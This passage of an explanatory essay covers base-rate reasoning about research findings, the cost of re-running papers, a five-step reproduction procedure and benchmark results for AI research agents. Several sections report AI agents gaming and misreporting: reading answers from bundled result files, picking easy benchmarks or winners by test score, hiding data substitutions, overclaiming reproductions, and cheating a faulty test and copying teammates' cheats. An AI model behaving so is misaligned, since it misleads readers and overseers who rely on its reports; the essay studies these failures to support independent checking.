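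*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) made this argument from base rates famous. Suppose researchers test 100,000 gene variants for a link with schizophrenia and about ten are truly linked. If the study has a 60% chance of detecting a true link (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a significant result multiplies the odds that a link is real by 0.60/0.05 = 12. This raises the probability from about 1 in 10,000 to only about 12 in 10,000.

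Ioannidis also added a term for bias, *u*, which is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that authors present as positive anyway. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, put the whole model into odds form. If α is the false-alarm rate and β the chance of missing a true effect, then

likelihood ratio = (1 − β(1 − u)) / (α(1 − u) + u)

With 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, the ratio is 16 without bias, 5.7 if *u* is 10%, and 1.7 if *u* is 50%. The invented figures of 90% and 50% are therefore close to what the model gives when *u* is 50%. Leaked test data, weak baselines and picking the best of many tries all increase *u*. In 2005, Ioannidis gave artificial intelligence as an example of a field where methods were still experimental and authors reported only their best results.

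The main reply, by the statisticians Goodman and Greenland (2007), was *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*. They agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular. In Ioannidis's illustrations, a finding is more likely true than false only if its probability was at least 50% before the study. They blamed two assumptions. First, the calculation treats all significant results alike, so a p-value of 0.001 counts for no more than one of 0.05. Second, it includes a bias term, *u*, that severely limits what any study can show, even when the term is small. If *u* is 10%, no study can multiply the odds that a finding is true by more than 1/u, or 10, however large the study is.

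Ioannidis (2007) argued in *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* that the equations can be used with any p-value, and that most findings outside large randomised trials would probably still have less than a 50% chance of being true even without bias.

The ceiling of 1/u is reasonable for templated papers, because a model that scores 99% on 10,000 leaked test cases has a tiny p-value even though the result is worthless. But Goodman and Greenland are right that the conclusion depends on assumed numbers. An agent should repeat the calculation with several values for the prior and the bias to see whether its decision changes.

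They also disputed the claim that findings are less reliable in popular fields. They argued that more studies produce more false positives but don't raise the share of positive results that are false. That is true if readers see every result. But if ten teams test a useless idea at the 5% level, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A reader who learns only that at least one team succeeded should multiply the odds that the idea works by about 2.5, not 16. Readers of templated papers are usually in that position, because failures are rarely published.

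A further problem is that the model treats every claim as either true or false, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* (2022) points out. A new method may be better by a tenth of a point or by five points. The agent should therefore first decide how large a gain would matter, then estimate how probable a gain that large is.

### When a re-run pays

Suppose a re-run succeeds 80% of the time if the gain is real and 10% of the time if it isn't, since luck or an undetected leak can reproduce a false gain. A success multiplies the odds that the gain is real by 8, raising the agent's belief from 31% to 78%. A failure multiplies those odds by 0.20/0.90, lowering the belief from 31% to 9%.

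Real replications can be just as informative. *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of links between gene variants and common diseases. Of 166 reported links that researchers had studied at least three times, only six held up consistently.

Whether a re-run is worth its price depends on what the user stands to gain or lose. Let acting on the result bring a benefit of 60 if it is right and a loss of 40 if it is wrong, and let the re-run cost 5. The units could be hours of work. At a belief of 31%, acting without a check gives on average

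0.31 × 60 − 0.69 × 40 = −9

If the agent checks first and acts only after a success, the average is

0.31 × 0.80 × 60 − 0.69 × 0.10 × 40 − 5 = +7

Ignoring the paper gives zero, so the re-run is the best choice. At other levels of belief it may not be:

| Belief after reading the paper | Act unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −30 | −4 | Ignore the paper |
| 31% | −9 | +7 | Check |
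| 50% | +10 | +17 | Check |
| 80% | +40 | +33 | Act |

With these values, a re-run is worth doing when the belief is between 17% and 65%. If the benefit and the loss were both ten times as large and the re-run still cost 5, the range would widen to 9% to 74%. Quick checks on the paper should come first, because they can move the belief out of the range with little effort.

The probability needed to justify acting also depends on the benefit and loss involved, so it is not always 50%. Without any further check, the probability must exceed loss/(benefit + loss), which is 40% here. Pauker made this point about medicine, where a probability well below one half can justify treatment if the disease is serious and the treatment's risks are modest.

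Prices are now low enough for this calculation to matter. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 100 machine-learning papers, at an average of $12 per attempt and $66 per confirmed reproduction. A new paper can cost less. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents produced 117 papers, experiments included, for about $9 each. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) adds that the author pays once for a paper, while every reader who wants to verify it pays again. If 50 readers share one re-run with its code and logs, a cost of 5 falls to 0.1 per reader.

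### Five steps, one change at a time

A re-run is most informative when the agent changes one thing at a time, because it can then tell which change made the gain disappear.

| Step | What the agent does | What it rules out if the gain survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original code | Runs the authors' program on their data | An invented or miscopied score |
| 2. New random seeds | Repeats the training with different random starting points | A lucky training run |
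| 3. Clean split | Separates the test cases again, before any preparation | Most kinds of data leakage, and selection on the test set |
| 4. Tuned simple baseline | Gives an ordinary method the same effort and the same data | A weak opponent |
| 5. Fresh data | Tests on cases from another place or period | A peculiarity of one dataset |

The agent should write down its target before it starts, or it may accept whatever result it gets. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues set one target number, the permitted deviation from it, and a computing budget. They chose the experiment that needed the least computing while still supporting the paper's central claim. One target was 79.42% accuracy on a standard set of satellite images.

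Before re-running the original code, the agent should delete any results that came with it, because it could otherwise read the answer from a file. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found such shortcuts in 20 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can re-run published code. *PAPERBENCHX* (UniPat AI, 2026), a test that covers several sciences, is stricter. Its evaluators re-run the agent's program from the beginning in a clean environment without internet access, and count only the results it produces there. Any leak in the original code will remain when the agent re-runs it.

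Most training starts from random numbers determined by a number called a seed, and re-running with new seeds shows how much the result varies with them. Suppose a paper reports a gain of 1.2 points, and five seeds give gains of 1.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4. The published figure is the best of the five. The average is 0.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 1.2, so the true gain could be zero. The baseline needs new seeds too. Because all five runs use the same test cases, new seeds can't show whether the gain depends on which test cases were chosen.

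To make a clean split, the agent removes duplicates, keeps each person's records on the same side, and fits any further preprocessing on the training set alone. It chooses the model that does best on a validation set and runs only that model on the test set. Repeating this with several splits shows how much the score depends on the split. A clean split doesn't help when an input gives away the answer, as creatinine does in some of the kidney studies, so the agent has to remove that input and retrain.

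If a paper's own method was tuned over 50 settings, the baseline should be tuned over 50 too. For a table of a few thousand patients, the baselines are usually logistic regression and one or two standard models based on decision trees, which an ordinary computer can train in minutes.

A claim about patients needs to be tested on a second dataset, because re-analyzing the original file can't show that its patients existed or that their labels were right. This is the hardest step, since the second dataset must measure the same things and have a known origin. If the agent can't find one, it should report that the gain holds on the original dataset and say that the medical claim is unresolved.

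The steps are ordered by how much effort they take, but an agent can depart from that order. If the paper suggests that the authors oversampled before splitting the data, the agent can go straight from the first step to the third.

### How often agents succeed

Two benchmarks shaped early expectations. PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from 2024 without the original code, and the best agent averaged 21% when the benchmark appeared in 2025. CORE-Bench supplies the code and data, but its hardest version withholds the instructions for running them. Scores on that version rose quickly, from 47% for a model released in May 2025 to 78% for Claude Opus 4.5 (Princeton University's leaderboard page, *Claude Code*). In December 2025, after a better set-up and some corrections to the grading, the benchmark's makers declared it solved (*Insights*, on their site).

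Nadgir and colleagues then corrected 15 faulty tasks, closed the shortcuts and tested again. The best agent got all 39 tasks right, and several others missed only one. Scores also depended heavily on the software that gives a model tools and returns the results to it. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the tasks in one such program and 95% in another.

These scores apply only to code that works. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that CORE-Bench took its tasks from a site for projects that already run, whereas in some fields more than half of reproduction attempts fail even with the original data and code. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers from open code and data, which succeeded for only a quarter of them.

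Newer tests include such papers. Salunkhe and colleagues selected papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and sorted them by what the authors had released. *PAPERBENCHX* has 93 tasks in fields such as chemistry, optics and robotics, where the agent has to use specialist software. *PRBench* (2026) has 30 physics tasks.

| Test | What the agent receives | Best agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench v1.1 | Working code and data | 100% of tasks |
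| *RECLAIM* | Code, data and trained model | 41% of papers |
| *RECLAIM* | Code and data, but no trained model | 27% of papers |
| *RECLAIM* | Public data, but no code | 15% of papers |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | Paper, task description and specialist software | 14% of tasks completed, average score 59% |
| *PRBench* | Physics papers | None reproduced end to end, overall score 34% |

Difficulty doesn't fully explain the drop from 100% to 41%. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, so stronger agents might do better on the same papers. *PAPERBENCHX* did include leading models from autumn 2026, and 71 of its 93 tasks were not solved by any of them.

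All of these numbers will soon be out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns against treating old test results as limits on what research agents can do, and notes that the best score on one set of machine-learning contests rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026.

In a small randomised experiment by Nadgir and colleagues on 20 machine-learning and social science papers, working with an agent cut the time people needed to reproduce a paper by more than half. The real saving was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished.

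#### Stopping too early

Agents often stop with most of their resources unused. Salunkhe and colleagues found that failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time. They also cite MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild whole programs. In 97.4% of MirrorCode runs, the agent submitted its work before using half its token budget. In their own experiment, the agents' most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A user should therefore specify the number of seeds and the comparisons in advance, rather than let the agent decide when it has done enough.

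### What the code and logs reveal

Agents also produce research, and their finished papers can hide how they got their results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two systems that carry out a project from idea to manuscript, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task, finding the hidden rule behind sequences of coloured shapes, so that no language model could have seen it in training. They then looked for four flaws:

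- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** When the systems could see the best previous scores, The AI Scientist v2 chose from the easiest fifth of the datasets 47% of the time, compared with 18% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list.
- **Leakage.** Neither system looked at the test answers. But both sometimes replaced the data or used only part of it without disclosing this in the paper. In four runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% to 100% where deliberate errors in the labels should have kept any honest score near 70% or 80%.
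- **Misusing measures.** Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems picked flattering measures, but the choice could depend on which measure the instructions listed first.
- **Picking winners by test score.** Each system chose among five finished experiments. When Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores and left the training and validation scores alone, The AI Scientist v2 picked the worst experiment 49% of the time, up from never. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

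The last flaw is the old error of reporting only the best of many tries, done automatically. A reader sees one experiment and can't tell that five were run.

Luo and colleagues next asked a language model to detect these flaws, first from the paper alone and then with the code and the logs, which record each step the system took. Half of the cases had the flaw in question.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
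|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects flagged | 47% | 78% |
| Other projects flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 51% | 74% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 1.1 | 2.6 |

A flag based on the paper alone is almost useless, since it multiplies the odds of a flaw by only 1.1. With everything available, accuracy improved most for leakage, from 46% to 80%. But the model still flagged 30% of the projects that didn't have the flaw, so a person or a re-run has to confirm its flags. The detector was a small model from 2025, and Luo and colleagues had planted some of the flaws by hand. A newer model might do better in both cases, but it still couldn't find a discarded experiment that the paper doesn't mention.

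Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test in May 2026. Three agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, each wrote 39 papers across 13 areas of computer science. An AI reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference. Reviewers who could also inspect the code and logs gave all three agents' papers lower scores.

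The researchers then compared the papers with the files and found that the reported results or settings didn't match in 5% of Codex's papers, 31% of Claude Code's and 77% of Kimi Code's. Half of all the papers had too little evidence, such as results from a single random seed or one small dataset, and all three agents tended to choose old baselines even when they had cited newer ones. None of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Giving Codex more powerful hardware didn't help. The differences between agents matter because readers can't tell from a polished manuscript which kind of agent produced it.

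### Why somebody else should check

An agent is a poor judge of a result it has just produced. In Salunkhe and colleagues' experiment, agents claimed 128 successful reproductions, but a separate model that inspected the evidence confirmed only 73. One agent claimed 43 successes where the model found 10. The most successful agent undercounted, claiming 19 where the model found 27.

Bad habits can also pass from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault or break the rules by writing code just to pass the test. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

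In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats went on to cheat anyway. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate fell to 39%.

These results suggest dividing the work between two agents. The agent that re-runs a paper should start in a new conversation, with the paper, the data and the code but without the producer's chat history or other agents' attempts. A second agent can read the logs and judge the outcome, since Vaid's reviewer recognised nearly every cheat it saw. This second agent should have read-only access, as Zhang and colleagues' reviewers did, so it can't alter the evidence. Using models from different companies is a sensible extra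 precaution.

Vaid studied only programming problems with a faulty test, so the percentages may not apply to research. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so a separate check is still needed whatever the model's brand.

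### When a re-run fails

A re-run may fail through the agent's own fault. The earlier calculation assumed that a re-run succeeds 80% of the time when the gain is real. Suppose the figure is only 41%, the best rate in *RECLAIM* when the authors had released everything. That rate covers all papers, including any whose claims are false, so it may be too low for real gains. But if it were right, a failure would lower the agent's belief that the gain is real from 31% to only 23%, instead of 9%. With an agent that weak, checking first would no longer be worthwhile, since the average result would be −0.1.

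People also fail to reproduce some papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite one long effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that, in a mass reproduction of 2,226 papers from ICML 2026, different teams got conflicting results for 242 of them. For each of those 242, at least one team's result must be misleading or come from different conditions.

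The agent's confidence doesn't help in deciding what to re-run. Nadgir and colleagues' agents solved 93% of their tasks but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

The logs are more useful, because they show what the agent did. Salunkhe and colleagues could classify about 300 failed attempts, and in only 76 of them did the agent run the right experiment and miss the target. In the others, it ran the wrong experiment, tested the wrong file, failed to install the software or never got a number. Those failures give hardly any reason to doubt the paper. Even the 76 are ambiguous, because a different seed or hardware can change a score.

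Four checks help to separate the agent's errors from the paper's:

1. **Reproduce the baseline first.** If the agent gets the published score for the old method but not for the new one, its data and measurements are probably in order.
2. **Use the authors' program where possible.** Of 73 successful attempts, 58 ran the authors' main script, compared with 160 of 299 failed ones. If the agent has to rebuild a part, it should compare that part with a number in the paper before continuing.
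3. **Compare the paper's settings with the released files.** For seven papers in *RECLAIM*, the two disagreed, which is neither the agent's mistake nor proof that the claim is false.
4. **Have a second agent try independently.** Two agents that get the same lower score are much better evidence against a paper than two that crash in different places.

A failed reproduction is most convincing when the agent can show what caused it. If a clean split removes the gain, the agent should put the suspected leak back and see whether the published score returns, as Vandewiele and colleagues did with oversampling in the studies of premature birth. A mistake by the agent is unlikely to produce both results. The agent should report "refuted" only if it has shown the cause in this way. Otherwise, it should report "not reproduced, cause unknown", along with what it ran.
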